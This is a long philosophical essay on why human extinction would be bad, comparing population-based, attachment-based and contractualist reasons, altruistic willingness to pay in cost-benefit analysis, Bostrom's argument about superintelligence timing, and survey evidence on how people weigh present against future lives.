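Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that extinction would wrong the dead, because earlier people sacrificed "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity and extinction would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. They think this holds even in a case like the one in which everyone freely agrees to stop having children, where love for existing children gave no clear reason to object.

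If a soldier died in 1944 so that later generations could live in freedom, it is hard to say whether the three generations who have done so are enough to fulfil his purpose or whether more must follow. Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, thinks the argument that such sacrifices give us reason to continue humanity relies on this ambiguity. She also objects that it assumes, without support, that people benefit from being brought into existence. If they don't, people who are never born miss out on nothing the soldier could have wanted for them.

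Kaczmarek and Beard reply that someone who makes a sacrifice for another person entrusts that person with a duty to get as much value from it as possible. This seems too strong for many ordinary sacrifices. A grandmother who scrubbed floors to pay for her daughter's schooling may have got everything she wanted when the daughter qualified as a nurse. And if people do benefit from existing, a duty to get as much as possible from past sacrifices could favour a very large population. That would bring the argument much closer to the longtermist view, despite its appeal to ancestors.

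Knutzen also doubts an argument in *The Precipice* that humanity should survive in order to right its past wrongs. Past injustice is a reason to make amends while there are people to make them, but it would be odd to have children for that purpose.

### Three futures compared

Suppose humanity could either die out in 2035 or continue in one of two ways. A modest humanity, with a billion people in each century, would last for 10,000 years and contain 100 billion people, about as many as have lived so far. A vast humanity, with ten billion people in each century, would last for a billion years and contain 100 quadrillion people.

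The reasons to avoid extinction differ sharply in how they rank the two gains.

| Reason | Gain from a modest humanity over extinction in 2035 | Further gain from a vast humanity |
|---|---|---|
| The number of future lives | 100 billion lives | About a million times as much |
| Scheffler's reasons of interest | Nearly everything people now alive need | Almost nothing |
| Love of humanity, or its final value | Humanity survives | More time, which may count for something, but nothing for extra people as such |
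| Knutzen's unfinished business | Perhaps enough time to finish | A great deal only if 10,000 years is too short |
| Debts to the dead | Their sacrifices go on helping people | Possibly very large, if the living must get as much from them as possible |

Someone who tries only to maximise the expected number of lives would give up a guaranteed modest future for two chances in a million of the vast one, with extinction in 2035 otherwise, because the gamble offers twice as many lives in expectation. Someone who loves humanity would think this insane, since humanity would almost certainly go extinct. Longtermists need not accept the gamble either. Ord argues that a moral theory can give equal weight to people at all times and still limit the sacrifices it demands of the present generation. He would even count someone moved purely by Burke's partnership as a longtermist, which is a much broader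 use of the word than the one based on the number of possible lives.

The contrast is clearest when the length of the future stays the same. Raising the modest population from one billion people per century to eleven billion would add a trillion lives over 10,000 years, ten times as many as the modest future contains, but humanity would not last any longer. For Frick or Scheffler, those extra lives need not add much, unless a larger population makes humanity safer or helps people to flourish.

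It is harder to say how much extra time matters. Someone who loves an old oak would like it to stand for another three hundred years and would presumably prefer three thousand, but might not care ten times as much about the longer period. None of these philosophers says how much more a longer future is worth, and the possible futures differ enormously in length: a billion years is 100,000 times as long as 10,000. If each extra century counted equally, the distant future would dominate a view based on love or final value too, even without counting the people who would live in it.

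How well future people live also matters. Owen Clifton, in a paper whose abstract Queen's University has posted, objects that a dystopia may contain more total happiness than a utopia. If people in the vast future were only a hundredth as happy as those in the modest one, their total happiness would still be 10,000 times as great. Yet few people would think losing that grim future was the greater tragedy. Scheffler can agree, since he wants the generations to continue only under conditions in which people flourish.

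### Greaves's defence of beneficence

Scheffler gives a role to beneficence, the concern to do good for people in general, but holds that some of people's strongest reasons to care about humanity's future come from their attachments. He criticizes the broadly utilitarian account for treating the subject as a matter of moral duty and relying on sympathy to motivate people.

Greaves, in her review of the book, thinks this exaggerates the difference. Utilitarianism is mainly a theory of what makes the world better, and some utilitarians do without the idea of obligation. Utilitarians also do not have to rely on sympathy, since most of them, including John Stuart Mill, have recognized other human motives as well.

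Greaves also doubts that love and valuation answer the question in the book's title. Telling people that they love humanity may help to motivate them, but it invites them to ask why they should love it. As for reasons of interest, she finds it "somewhat grotesque" to protect quadrillions of future people because doing so makes one feel better about cycling to work. Scheffler rejects that reading and says that people have an interest in humanity's survival partly because future generations already matter to them. Greaves replies that reasons of interest then add nothing new, since love and valuation already cover people's attachment to future generations, and the utilitarian account already covers the claim that future generations simply matter.

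Greaves herself suggests that future generations matter, that decent people recognise this, and that they love humanity as a result. The comparison of futures counts against this as a description of ordinary love. If people loved humanity because they recognised how much good its future could contain, they should care more as that future grew, and the extra trillion lives should excite them. Greaves could answer that people are bad at feeling the size of large numbers. But people who want the blue whale to survive make no mistake about numbers when they don't want a billion whales, and love of humanity may be similar.

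Her question about why humanity deserves love is harder to avoid. Meijers and Wolters doubt that anyone can answer it without appealing to moral commitments. They also suspect that Scheffler relies on a ranking of outcomes he claims not to need, because he treats a world where humans go on flourishing as better than one where they do not. But that ranking need not depend on how many people exist, so it could still be very different from a utilitarian one.

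### Whether the reasons bind everyone

Scheffler's reasons of love do not apply to a man who is fond of his dog and his garden but hardly cares what happens to the rest of humanity. Scheffler thinks there are also reasons that do not depend on attachment, but he considers them weaker. If Frick is right that humanity has final value, the man has a reason to help sustain it whatever he feels, just as he has a reason not to burn a great painting that bores him. Kaczmarek and Beard would say that he owes something to the dead, whose sacrifices have presumably benefited him too.

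In *A good exit*, Handfield thinks that the most important reasons to prolong the species are partial ones, which belong mainly to its last few generations. Postponing the end would keep their projects from being cut short. But some generation has to be the last, and the philosopher James Lenman points out that from an impersonal standpoint it isn't obvious that the date matters. Handfield answers that delay benefits the people who would otherwise have been last, while those who end up last would not have existed without it. If extinction is a thousand years away, however, this gives the man with the dog almost no reason to act, and his neighbours very little more.

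Meijers and Wolters suggest that other people's attachment to humanity's future could bind even someone who doesn't share it. If justice requires people to protect one another's ability to live good lives, and most people need humanity to have a future in order to live theirs, then he owes it to his contemporaries, rather than to anyone unborn, not to endanger that future. This obligation should hold as long as enough people care about humanity's future, and would lapse if everybody stopped caring.

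Meijers and Wolters also worry that non-moral reasons will be fairly trivial. Rich people may have many non-moral reasons to want an end to global poverty, but these matter little compared with how bad poverty itself is. The comparison works well for a future in which people suffer, but less well for a painless end to human births. That ending has no suffering victims, so for someone who sees no reason to create happy people, attachment may be the main reason to want humanity to continue.

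### Whether love of humanity reaches individual people

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace thinks people can love humanity in an "enriched" sense, as a species with a long history of cultural and personal meaning. In his view, this love gives them reason to care about later generations, but not a direct concern for the fate of each future person. Similarly, a long-time football supporter can badly want their club to be winning in 2080 without having any feelings about the people who will be playing for it then.

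In *On the love for humanity and future generations*, Sauchelli (2025) argues from people's reactions to various possible futures that they care directly about humanity's survival and flourishing, and so about future generations, and that this concern deserves to be called love. This conflicts with Wallace's view less than it may seem to, because caring about future generations does not by itself mean caring about the individuals in them.

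Crocker tests what people are attached to by imagining that aliens kidnap the residents of Kathmandu or Calgary and raise their descendants, who are as human as anyone, in complete ignorance of Earth's culture. He thinks that interest, valuation and reciprocity would give us no reason to care about these descendants, leaving only beneficence and perhaps love. He might still want to send them parcels, knowing that he would never hear whether they arrived. If love of humanity is love of a shared history, as Wallace holds, then the reason to send the parcels must be beneficence.

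The same division could arise without aliens. Wallace mentions Nietzsche's worry that a society that met everyone's basic needs might produce no great cultural achievements. Someone who loved only humanity in the enriched sense might then prefer a future with great music in which most people were miserable. To object on behalf of the majority, they would need to care about those people's welfare.

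## Counting only people now alive, with and without their concern for the future

Love of humanity, hopes for unfinished science and gratitude to the dead are attitudes of living people, so the present-person view might be able to take them into account without counting anybody unborn. Whether it should do so depends partly on why anyone would count only the living. The best-known reasons come from a debate about whether couples ought to have children because the children would be happy.

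### Narveson on having happy children

Critics of utilitarianism used to object that it would oblige everyone to have as many children as possible, so long as the children would be more happy than miserable. Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, replied that it has no such implication. He read the classical principle, that everyone should be as happy as possible, to mean that *if* a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible. On this reading, the principle does not determine how many people there should be.

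Narveson separates a birth's effects on the child from its effects on everyone else. A baby may delight her grandparents or grow up to bring peace to the world, and utilitarians count those effects as usual. He denies only that the baby's own happiness is a reason to have her:

1. People have a duty only if they can say whose happiness is at stake, and whether an action would raise or lower it.
2. Apart from its effects on others, having a happy child makes nobody who already exists any happier.
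3. It doesn't make the child happier than she would otherwise have been either, because without the birth there is no child to compare her with.
4. So the child's happiness gives nobody a duty to have her.

Adding happy people can raise the general happiness without making anyone already alive happier. Narveson imagines a king telling the people of Fervia that their general happiness will soon increase, because a city of extremely happy Martians is about to join the country. The average will rise, but no Fervian will be any happier, and the Fervians would be right to feel cheated. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart admitted that he preferred a universe of two million happy beings to one of a million equally happy ones. Narveson doesn't object to this preference but thinks it "purely a matter of taste".

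Miserable children are a harder case. If a child can't be happier for having been born, presumably she can't be unhappier for it either, and then it is unclear what is wrong with having a child who will be in pain all her life. Narveson answers that someone breaks a duty to relieve suffering only if there is a person who suffers and gets no relief. Parents who knowingly have a child with an incurable, painful disease make it certain that this duty will be broken. A couple who decide against having a happy child fail nobody, because there is no child whom they have left less happy than she could have been.

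The comparison with promises in Frick's later work goes back to Narveson. *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (Frick 2014) defends the same contrast between miserable and happy children, known as the procreation asymmetry. Broome (2005) says he shares the neutral attitude to making happy people, which he calls "our commonest intuition", but he is also one of its most important critics.

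The same reasoning applies to the end of humanity. If nobody is born after 2035, nobody is deprived of happiness they were owed. But Narveson's argument does not establish the present-person view, because the condition "if a person exists" is not limited to people alive now. The argument gives a reason to leave out people who never exist, but not the girl born in 2030 and killed in 2035.

Probably the best reason for counting only people now alive is political. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, point out that many people reject the idea that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. A government that acted on this idea might pay researchers to abandon slightly risky technologies, keep people permanently sealed in underground colonies, and cut pensions and medical care to fund these measures. Voters would reject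 such policies. But almost everybody accepts that living people count, and Shulman and Thornley argue that living people's interests alone justify far more spending on preventing catastrophes. Someone can accept this case for using the present-person view where people have to agree on a policy, and still believe that future people matter just as much.

### Finneron-Burns on who could object

Contractualists reach a similar position by a different route. On T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it, and their objections must be about what the principle would do to individuals. In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

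- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- Rational life and civilisation would be lost.
- Existing people would suffer pain or death.
- There would be various psychological traumas.

She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two, because people who never exist cannot object, and the loss of civilisation is not in itself a loss to any individual, setting aside those who would miss it.

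How wrong an extinction is therefore depends on how it happens. If an AI system killed everyone in a week, eight billion people would have about as strong an objection as anyone can have. If everyone freely chose to stop having children, perhaps only those traumatised by the prospect could object. Yet the world would be equally empty in both cases, so people who think that emptiness is itself terrible will feel that contractualism has missed something.

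Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, question Finneron-Burns and Frick's shared assumption that never existing cannot harm anyone and so nobody has a claim to be brought into existence. They think the two philosophers' own moral theories leave room for such claims. Parfit had suggested that coming into existence can be good for a person even if never existing would not have been worse for them. But a claim to exist would be peculiar, because only people who exist could have it, and for them it has already been met. Contractualists may be able to allow such claims, but this gives them a principled reason not to.

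Finneron-Burns's list already reflects living people's concern for the future, because some of the psychological traumas on it would come from knowing that humanity was about to end.

### Losses that people feel

If Ana loses interest in her work because she learns that no more children will be born, her life becomes less enjoyable and perhaps less meaningful. Any assessment that counts only people now alive can include this harm to her without a theory about possible people.

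But Ana feels this loss only if she hears the news. Suppose an AI system kills everyone one night in 2035, and nobody suspects anything that afternoon. Nobody comes to see their work as pointless or grieves for humanity. If only felt losses count, the end of humanity adds nothing to the loss of eight billion lives. Earlier warnings might have frightened people for years, and that fear counts, but it would count just as much if the catastrophe never came.

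A government that cared only about people's distress about humanity's future could do as well by hiding a danger as by removing it. Scheffler's example of a drug that makes Ana falsely believe humanity has a future suggests why this is unsatisfactory. Ana's distress may be what lowers her welfare, but she wants later generations to exist.

### Wishes that come to nothing

Some philosophers think that a person's life goes worse whenever one of her preferences is frustrated, whether or not she finds out. Shulman and Thornley note that on this unrestricted theory of welfare, people are directly worse off when the world goes against their moral commitments. The Tuesday catastrophe would then harm Ana in two ways, by killing her and by frustrating her wish for humanity to continue.

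The unrestricted theory counts the satisfaction of any preference as good for the person who has it. Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a disease that people believe is fatal, and strongly wanting her to recover. She recovers much later, when he has forgotten all about her. It is hard to believe that her recovery makes *his* life go better. A common remedy is to count only preferences about one's own life. A father's wish to have raised his daughter well would count, and so would a cancer researcher's wish for her work to save people. Ana's wish that there be humans in the year 3000 probably would not, unless she has devoted her life to something that depends on their existence.

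If people's preferences can be frustrated after they die, either version would extend the present-person view to cover those later events. A catastrophe in 2140 would take almost no years of life from people now alive, but it could still ruin what they had worked for.

Invented figures can illustrate how much this might add. Suppose that eight billion people have an average of 40 years left, and that knowing humanity will end makes each year a tenth worse. Suppose also that the average person would give up one year of life for humanity to continue, even if they would never learn whether it did.

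| How humanity ends | Years of life lost by people now alive | Felt loss, as equivalent years | Frustrated wish, as equivalent years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies now, without warning | 320 billion | None | 8 billion |
| Everyone dies after a year's warning | 312 billion | 0.8 billion | 8 billion |
| Births stop, but nobody dies early | None | 32 billion | 8 billion |
| Everyone dies in 2140, without warning | Almost none | None | Up to 8 billion |

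If a catastrophe kills everyone now alive, their wish for humanity to continue adds 2.5% to their loss, assuming each would give up one year of life for that continuation. If they would give up ten years, it adds 25%. If births stop and nobody dies early, this concern accounts for the entire loss in the table, which omits the further loss to people who had hoped for children.

The value of the frustrated wish is also limited to what living people would give up for it. For most people that must be less than everything they have, however many trillions of people might have lived. Including the wish therefore brings the present-person view only part of the way towards the longtermist one.

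### Posner and Sunstein on paying for moral commitments

Economists usually measure the strength of such wishes in money instead of years of life. Presidential orders require American agencies to set out the costs and benefits of major regulations, and the agencies often value a benefit by what people would pay for it. Posner and Sunstein (2017), in *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, propose that agencies also include what people would pay to see their moral commitments upheld. Shulman and Thornley call this altruistic willingness to pay.

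Posner and Sunstein describe a man named Sam who donates $1,000 a year to protect dolphins from fishing nets. Killing dolphins harms both the dolphins and Sam, who feels a pang of unhappiness whenever he hears of it. The amount Sam would pay to prevent the killing measures only the harm to him. If everyone like Sam disappeared, no one would pay to prevent it, but the dolphins would be harmed just as much.

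They treat future generations in the same way. Whether or not agencies count future people directly, they should at least count them "in a derivative fashion", to the extent that living Americans want to protect them.

American regulators had already done something similar in other areas. The Department of Justice calculated that rules making toilets accessible to wheelchair users would break even if the average American valued each requirement at a few cents a year. In assessing rules against rape in prisons, it used a survey in which people put the value of preventing one rape at about $310,000. A federal court also struck down a method of assessing environmental damage because the method ignored what people would pay to preserve wilderness they might never visit.

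Posner and Sunstein want to count losses of welfare, so they exclude anyone who would pay to protect dolphins but would feel nothing if the dolphins died. They suspect that people normally do suffer when their commitments are violated, which makes willingness to pay a good proxy for the loss. That is plausible for Sam, who would still be alive after the dolphins died, but human extinction would kill everybody who would have minded it. By their reasoning, an agency could count the comfort people get from knowing humanity is safer, but apparently not their commitment to humanity's survival, because nobody would be alive to suffer if it were violated.

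Shulman and Thornley are in a better position here, since they allow for theories on which a frustrated preference is a loss even if the person never feels it. They also argue, on grounds other than welfare, that people working on government policy ought to respect their fellow citizens' preferences. If citizens want to pay for humanity's protection, a democratic government can provide it without finding out whether it will make them happier.

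### Whether altruism counts people twice

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to counting preferences about how other people fare. Suppose a city can build either a swimming pool or a theatre, and many people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If their wishes count, each swimmer benefits twice, once from her own preference and once from an admirer's. Posner and Sunstein doubt that this is double counting, since the preferences belong to different people. They add that the problem does not arise when American consumers care about suffering in Rwanda.

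Dworkin's objection has some force when an old man cares about his living granddaughter. An assessment that counts only people now alive already includes her interests in full, so adding his concern gives her more weight than a child with no grandparents. The objection has much less force when he cares about great-grandchildren who have not been born, because the assessment doesn't otherwise include them.

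Economists have a different worry, which the US Environmental Protection Agency has raised in its guidelines. People who care about each other's benefits usually care about each other's costs too, and an assessment that includes only the benefits will approve projects that nobody should want. Suppose two neighbours could build a flood barrier that would cost each of them $100 and give each $90 worth of protection, so it isn't worth building. Now suppose each cares half as much about the other's gains as about their own. That adds $45 to each one's benefit, for a total of $135, and the barrier seems worthwhile. But each should also mind the other's spending, which adds $50 to each one's cost, for a total of $150. When both are included, the cost again exceeds the benefit, so altruism doesn't change the result.

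Shulman and Thornley accept this point but deny that it applies to projects that benefit later generations at the expense of the living. If the two neighbours pay for something that helps people in 2200, those people benefit without bearing any of the cost, so the neighbours' concern for them doesn't cancel out.

The reply seems right as long as living people pay the cost. But if a government borrows for fifty years to build a shelter, or leaves later taxpayers to maintain it, part of the cost falls on the people the shelter is meant to help. When a precaution protects living and future people, as many do, the neighbours' concern for each other still cancels out, and only their concern for people in 2200 should count as an extra benefit.

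### Five dollars a year

Shulman and Thornley apply altruistic willingness to pay to what they call pure longtermist goods, which do little for people now alive but improve humanity's long-term prospects. Their main example is a refuge, a large and well-equipped shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. A refuge would save only a tiny share of people now alive, so it would protect them poorly. But if 330 million US citizens were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough to build extensive refuges.

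That is a lot of money for refuges, but it suggests little concern. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 is $11.8 million for each life saved through small reductions in many people's risks. By that standard, a person would pay $5 to reduce their own chance of dying by about one in 2.4 million, and saving 140 lives is worth $1.65 billion. However, the $5 would buy only an improvement in humanity's chances of survival, so people could value survival itself far more highly.

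Shulman and Thornley offer the $5 as an illustration, and surveys may not produce a reliable figure to replace it. Posner and Sunstein explain why with an example that also happens to use $5. A survey could easily find, they suggest, that the average American would pay $5 a year to reduce harm to fish in the Atlantic. But other surveys might get the same answer for a thousand other causes, which would imply that the average person has a "moral budget" of $5,000, at a time when the median household income was about $56,000. People who had to divide their money among all thousand causes might offer almost nothing for any one of them.

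Donations show what people actually give up, but they can understate people's concern. Some people don't trust charities or never get round to giving, and others would give only if they were sure many others would too. A tax can provide that assurance, so someone who has never donated to a refuge might sincerely vote to pay $5 for one.

Altruistic willingness to pay also changes with public opinion. Shulman and Thornley hope that longtermists will raise it by making their case, as environmentalists did for their cause over about six decades. If they succeed, the measured cost of extinction will rise, although nothing will have changed for the people who would never be born. Someone who wants humanity to die out for the sake of other animals would presumably lower it. These changes are reasonable if the figure measures what living people have at stake, but they make it a poor measure of what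 future people are worth.

### Bostrom on grandparents and grandchildren

Bostrom discusses a more personal concern, for one's own grandchildren, in his paper on when to develop superintelligence. He expects that superintelligence could greatly extend lives if it went well. Old people therefore have the most to lose from waiting, since many would die before it arrived, while the young have less to lose by waiting until it is safer. Yet an old woman might prefer a delay for her grandchildren's sake.

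Bostrom replies that young people also care about their older relatives. A young man might accept a somewhat riskier date because his grandmother will not live to see a later one. Concern for relatives might therefore be "roughly a wash". He thinks concern for friends has no clear direction, because the very old have lost many friends and the very young have not yet made many. A policy that gave extra weight to the worse off, and so to the old, would also give extra weight to the younger people they care about, which he expects to favour delay slightly.

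Suppose a delay would add three years to Maya's life expectancy and take three from that of her 80-year-old great-grandmother, Rosa, so the gain and loss cancel out. If each cares half as much about the other's years as about her own, Maya's gain and Rosa's loss both shrink to one and a half years and still cancel out. But if Rosa cares about Maya's years as much as her own, while Maya cares only a quarter as much about Rosa's, Rosa is indifferent and Maya still gains two and a quarter years, which makes the delay worthwhile.

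Whether the two cancel therefore depends on how strong the love is in each direction. The number of relatives can't make them unequal, because every grandparent with a living grandchild is matched by a grandchild with a living grandparent. But the strength may well differ. A six-month-old has no opinion about how long her grandparents should live, and many parents would give up years of their lives for a child without wanting the child to do the same for them. Bostrom assumes the two are roughly equal, without giving evidence, though he says only that they *might* cancel.

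The argument does not work at all for unborn descendants. Maya's parents may already care about the son she might have in 2056, but he has no wishes about how long they should live, and the present-person view wouldn't count his wishes even if he had any. The concern is one-sided, and no old person is in a corresponding position.

Bostrom's calculations leave this concern out. In a footnote, he classes preferences about possible future generations as "non-person-affecting". This is a sensible way to limit the scope of his assessment, and he leaves the impersonal perspective, which includes future generations, for later work. The classification is harder to defend as a limit on what living people have at stake, because a living person's wish for a great-grandchild is as much their own as their love for a grandchild. A couple trying for a baby also have a great deal at stake in a child who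 is not yet anyone in particular, which counts against the possible reply that only love for particular people becomes part of one's own good.

Concern for the unborn would usually favour caution. People who would be born in 2056 lose almost nothing if superintelligence arrives in 2045 instead of 2035, provided it is there when they need it, but they will never be born if it kills their parents first. The exception is when delay makes extinction more likely overall, because it leaves humanity exposed to some other danger, such as engineered diseases, that superintelligence would have helped to prevent. Maya's parents would then have reason to hurry for their grandson's sake.

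## How strong ordinary concern for later generations is

Maya's parents would want AI delayed or hurried for their grandson's sake only if their concern for him outweighs what they stand to gain or lose themselves. People disagree about how much unborn descendants matter to most people. When Bostrom posted his paper in 2026 on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss AI risk, some of the argument in the comments was about this.

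### The exchange on LessWrong

Jan Kulveit, one of the commenters, objected that calculations of life-years leave out things ordinary people want, such as happy lives for their children and the survival of the world. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum, thought this made the paper a poor guide to policy. He wrote that people's concern for the future of humanity is "really quite strong", though he doubted that it is coherent. He pointed out that governments plan climate regulations with the coming decades in mind and expect nuclear waste stores to hold for hundreds of years. He was also confident that practically any elected politician would call it extremely catastrophic for everyone in the world to become infertile, even if they all lived happily until they died.

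Bostrom agreed that governments don't follow any one moral view consistently, but he thought they come closer to benefiting existing citizens than to benefiting all possible future people neutrally. They spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for the current population, and they run up debts that later taxpayers must service. He suggested that their net spending on future generations may be negative.

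Another commenter asked how anyone would test Habryka's claim, and thought almost every available measure counts against it. The commenter noted that birth rates are falling across the world, people discount the future heavily in their personal finances, and emissions keep rising after decades of debate.

They disagreed less than this suggests. Habryka said he meant only that people are far from indifferent to extinction, not that they care about future generations as much as about the living. The sceptical commenter granted that most people have some concern for humanity's future, but doubted that it is strong enough to override their interest in avoiding Alzheimer's disease or keeping their parents alive. The dispute therefore depends on how much people would give up for later generations, and most of the evidence that the two sides cited doesn't measure that.

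### Climate policy, debt and birth rates

Climate policy is weak evidence either way about how much people care about later generations, because it affects so many people who are already alive. Graham, Bland and Cookson (2017), in *Do people favour policies that protect future generations?*, point out that children born in 2017 in Japan, Australia, Spain or Singapore could expect to be alive in 2100. A government that plans for 2080 may therefore be thinking of today's toddlers. Weak climate action fails those toddlers too, so if it showed that people hardly care about later generations, it would also show that they hardly care about their own small children, which is implausible. A likelier explanation for weak action is that each country pays for its own emissions cuts while the whole world shares the benefit, so even a country whose people care deeply about their children has an incentive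 to leave the cuts to others.

Nuclear waste is a better test, because a store built to last for centuries probably won't leak until everyone alive today is dead. Governments' rules for storing it suggest they think they owe something to the people who will be alive then. But the rules also protect people who live near the site now, and the cost is small compared with what governments spend on pensions or hospitals. The rules' concern for later generations is also limited to the welfare of whoever lives near the store, and doesn't extend to whether anyone will live there.

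Public debt is weaker evidence of indifference to later generations than it looks. If a government borrows to build a bridge that lasts eighty years, later taxpayers inherit the bridge as well as the debt. Borrowing to pay for today's pensions more clearly passes on a bill, but voters may expect later taxpayers to be richer. At the 1.2% annual growth that Arrow assumed, incomes double in under sixty years. Someone could care a great deal about their grandchildren and still let them pay part of the bill because they will be wealthier.

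Falling birth rates are harder to explain away because they reflect people's choices about their own descendants. If couples stop at one child to protect their careers or standard of living, their wish for more descendants evidently does not override everything else. But the number of children people have also depends on the price of housing and childcare, their health, and whether they find a partner in time. A woman who wanted three children but could afford only one has not shown that she cares little about posterity. Graham and colleagues note that even in high-income countries with low birth rates, the large majority of adults are parents and most people over 60 are grandparents.

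Birth rates are even weaker evidence of whether people want humanity to continue. One couple's decision makes no noticeable difference to humanity's survival, so they can want the species to last and still choose not to have a child. A low birth rate also doesn't mean that extinction is near. If women everywhere had 1.5 children each, when about 2.1 would keep numbers steady, each generation would be about 70% as large as the last. Births would take about seven generations, or some two hundred years, to fall by 90%, and people could decide to have more children at any point in that time.

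### One life today or several later

Researchers can ask people directly how they weigh lives saved now against lives saved later. *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) reports telephone surveys of about 3,000 American households in 1990 and 1991. In a typical question, pollution will kill 100 people this year and 200 people 25 years from now, and the government can afford only one of two equally expensive programmes. Respondents chose whether it should save the 100 or the 200. A follow-up question changed the number of later lives to find roughly the number at which each person would switch. The time horizon varied between groups.

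| When the later lives are saved | People answering | Later lives equal to one life today, for the median person | Equivalent annual discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 5 years | 475 | 2.3 | 17% |
| In 10 years | 480 | 3 | 11% |
| In 25 years | 462 | 6 | 7% |
| In 50 years | 528 | 11 | 5% |
| In 100 years | 442 | 45 | 4% |

Taken at face value, these answers suggest very little concern for distant generations. Treating one life today as equal to 45 lives a century from now corresponds to a generational weight of about 0.32, which is lower than either Nordhaus's or Stern's rate implies. If that weight applied to every generation, all later generations together would count for about half as much as the present one. Of the people asked about the 100-year horizon, 47% preferred saving 100 lives today to saving 7,000 a century later. But about one person in ten would rather save fewer lives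 in the future than more lives today, and some of them spoke of a responsibility to later generations.

But much of this discounting has nothing to do with later generations. Nearly everyone whose life could be saved five years from now is already alive, yet the median person counted one life saved today as equal to more than two saved then. The weight of a life falls to a sixth of its present level in the first 25 years, when most of the people concerned belong to generations that already exist, and by a further factor of seven or eight over the following 75 years.

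In a survey of the Washington area, Cropper and colleagues asked people who always chose to save lives today why they did so. About 31% said that technological progress would make it possible to save people in the future, and another 15% said that the future is uncertain. These are beliefs about what will happen, and someone who holds them could value a life in 2091 exactly as much as a life in 1991. However, 32% said that one should live day by day, which sounds more like real indifference. Only 6.5% said that the life saved might be their own or a relative's.

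Cropper and colleagues concede that a telephone call of about fifteen minutes is an imperfect way to ask about choices this difficult. They also found that the order of the questions slightly affected the answers. Still, people were not answering at random, since more of them chose the later programme when it saved more lives, and fewer chose it when those lives were further in the future.

### Asking about "your grandchildren's generation"

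Frederick (2003), in *Measuring intergenerational time preference*, gave 401 people several versions of the choice between present and future lives. The results varied widely with the wording, partly because some versions brought considerations such as uncertainty to mind and others did not. Many versions revealed no preference for present generations.

In one version, respondents chose between a programme that would save 300 lives in "your generation" and none later, and another that would save 100 in each of three generations, their own, their children's and their grandchildren's. Graham and colleagues report that 80% chose to spread the lives equally. Both programmes save 300 people, so anyone who gave later generations even slightly less weight should have preferred the first. But people also like equal shares, and many would probably divide the lives equally between three towns without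 thinking about how much each town matters.

Graham and colleagues ran a much larger study, questioning a random sample of nearly 10,000 British adults in a face-to-face government survey. In 2013 and early 2014 they asked people to choose between health policies that would save lives, and over the following year they asked others about policies to prevent disastrous floods. After seeing how popular equal shares were in the first version, they replaced that option with one whose benefits grow with each generation.

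The benefits in the table are millions of lives saved or hundreds of floods prevented in the respondent's own generation, their children's and their grandchildren's. The percentages are approximate, and the remaining respondents had no preference.

| Version | Benefits to the three generations | Chose it for saving lives | Chose it for floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3, 2, 1 | 13% | 29% |
| First | 0, 3, 3 | 25% | 25% |
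| First | 2, 2, 2 | 54% | 40% |
| Second | 3, 2, 1 | 23% | 32% |
| Second | 0, 3, 3 | 23% | 21% |
| Second | 1, 2, 3 | 51% | 40% |

The policy that does most for the respondent's own generation never received more than about a third of the answers. It should have won easily if people prefer "to defer costs to future generations", as British Treasury guidance at the time assumed.

These figures cannot be reduced to a single generational weight, because no constant weight would favour the most popular choice in each version, except as a tie. Every health policy saves six million lives in total. If each generation counts *w* times as much as the one before it, the policy that favours the respondent's own generation is worth 3 + 2*w* + *w*², the policy that does nothing for that generation is worth 3*w* + 3*w*², and the equal policy is worth 2 + 2*w* + 2*w*². The first is best for any *w* below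 1, the second is best for any *w* above 1, and all three are equally good if *w* is exactly 1. The same is true when a policy worth 1 + 2*w* + 3*w*² replaces the equal one.

Half of the people asked about saving lives were therefore probably not adding up weighted lives. They may have wanted to avoid leaving any generation out, or liked the idea of things getting steadily better. Their answers do show that most people find a policy of putting their own generation first unattractive, at least when, as in this survey, they don't have to pay for the policy they choose and are answering an interviewer in person.

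These answers may also reflect concern for people already alive rather than for the unborn. The average respondent was about 50, so their children's generation would already have been alive, as would most of the grandchildren's generation for respondents in their seventies. A grandmother who thinks only of her living grandchildren could choose any of the policies that favour later generations, and the present-person view counts those grandchildren in full.

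### What parents and older people choose

The two surveys gave conflicting results on whether parents show more concern for later generations than other people do, as we would expect if that concern grows out of love for one's own children. Cropper and colleagues found that people with children under 18 at home discounted later lives more steeply than others, by about one and a half percentage points a year over horizons of 25 years or longer. They found no clear difference over five or ten years. In the British survey, people who had never been responsible for a child were more likely to favour their own generation when lives were at stake. Their odds of doing so were 1.4 to 1.5 times those of people who had raised children in the past, after allowing for age, education and health.

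Both results make sense if parents are thinking about particular children. A father who hears "100 lives now or 200 lives 25 years from now" may picture his six-year-old, who needs protection now and will be 31 by the later date. Cropper and colleagues suggest this explanation. When an interviewer asks him about "your children's generation" instead, his concern for the same child is a reason to choose the later benefits.

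The flood questions come closer to testing parents' attitudes to climate change, since Graham and colleagues asked them during and after a winter of exceptional flooding in Britain. Among people with children at home, 26% to 28% chose the policy that favoured their own generation, compared with 26% to 33% of people who had never had responsibility for a child. Parenthood had no clear effect after adjustment for age and other differences. This gives little support to the idea that parenthood makes people much more protective of the distant future.

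Older people were somewhat more likely to favour the present in both surveys. Over the longer horizons, the American respondents' discount rate rose by about 0.7 percentage points with each extra ten years of age. In Britain, the odds of putting one's own generation first rose by about 1% with each year of age. Research on generativity (concern for the next generation) in later life gave some reason to expect the opposite. Self-interest might explain the age difference, because an old person is less likely to benefit from a later programme. But in the American national survey, the 40% of respondents who said they had considered the effects on themselves or their families were not significantly more likely to choose saving lives today.

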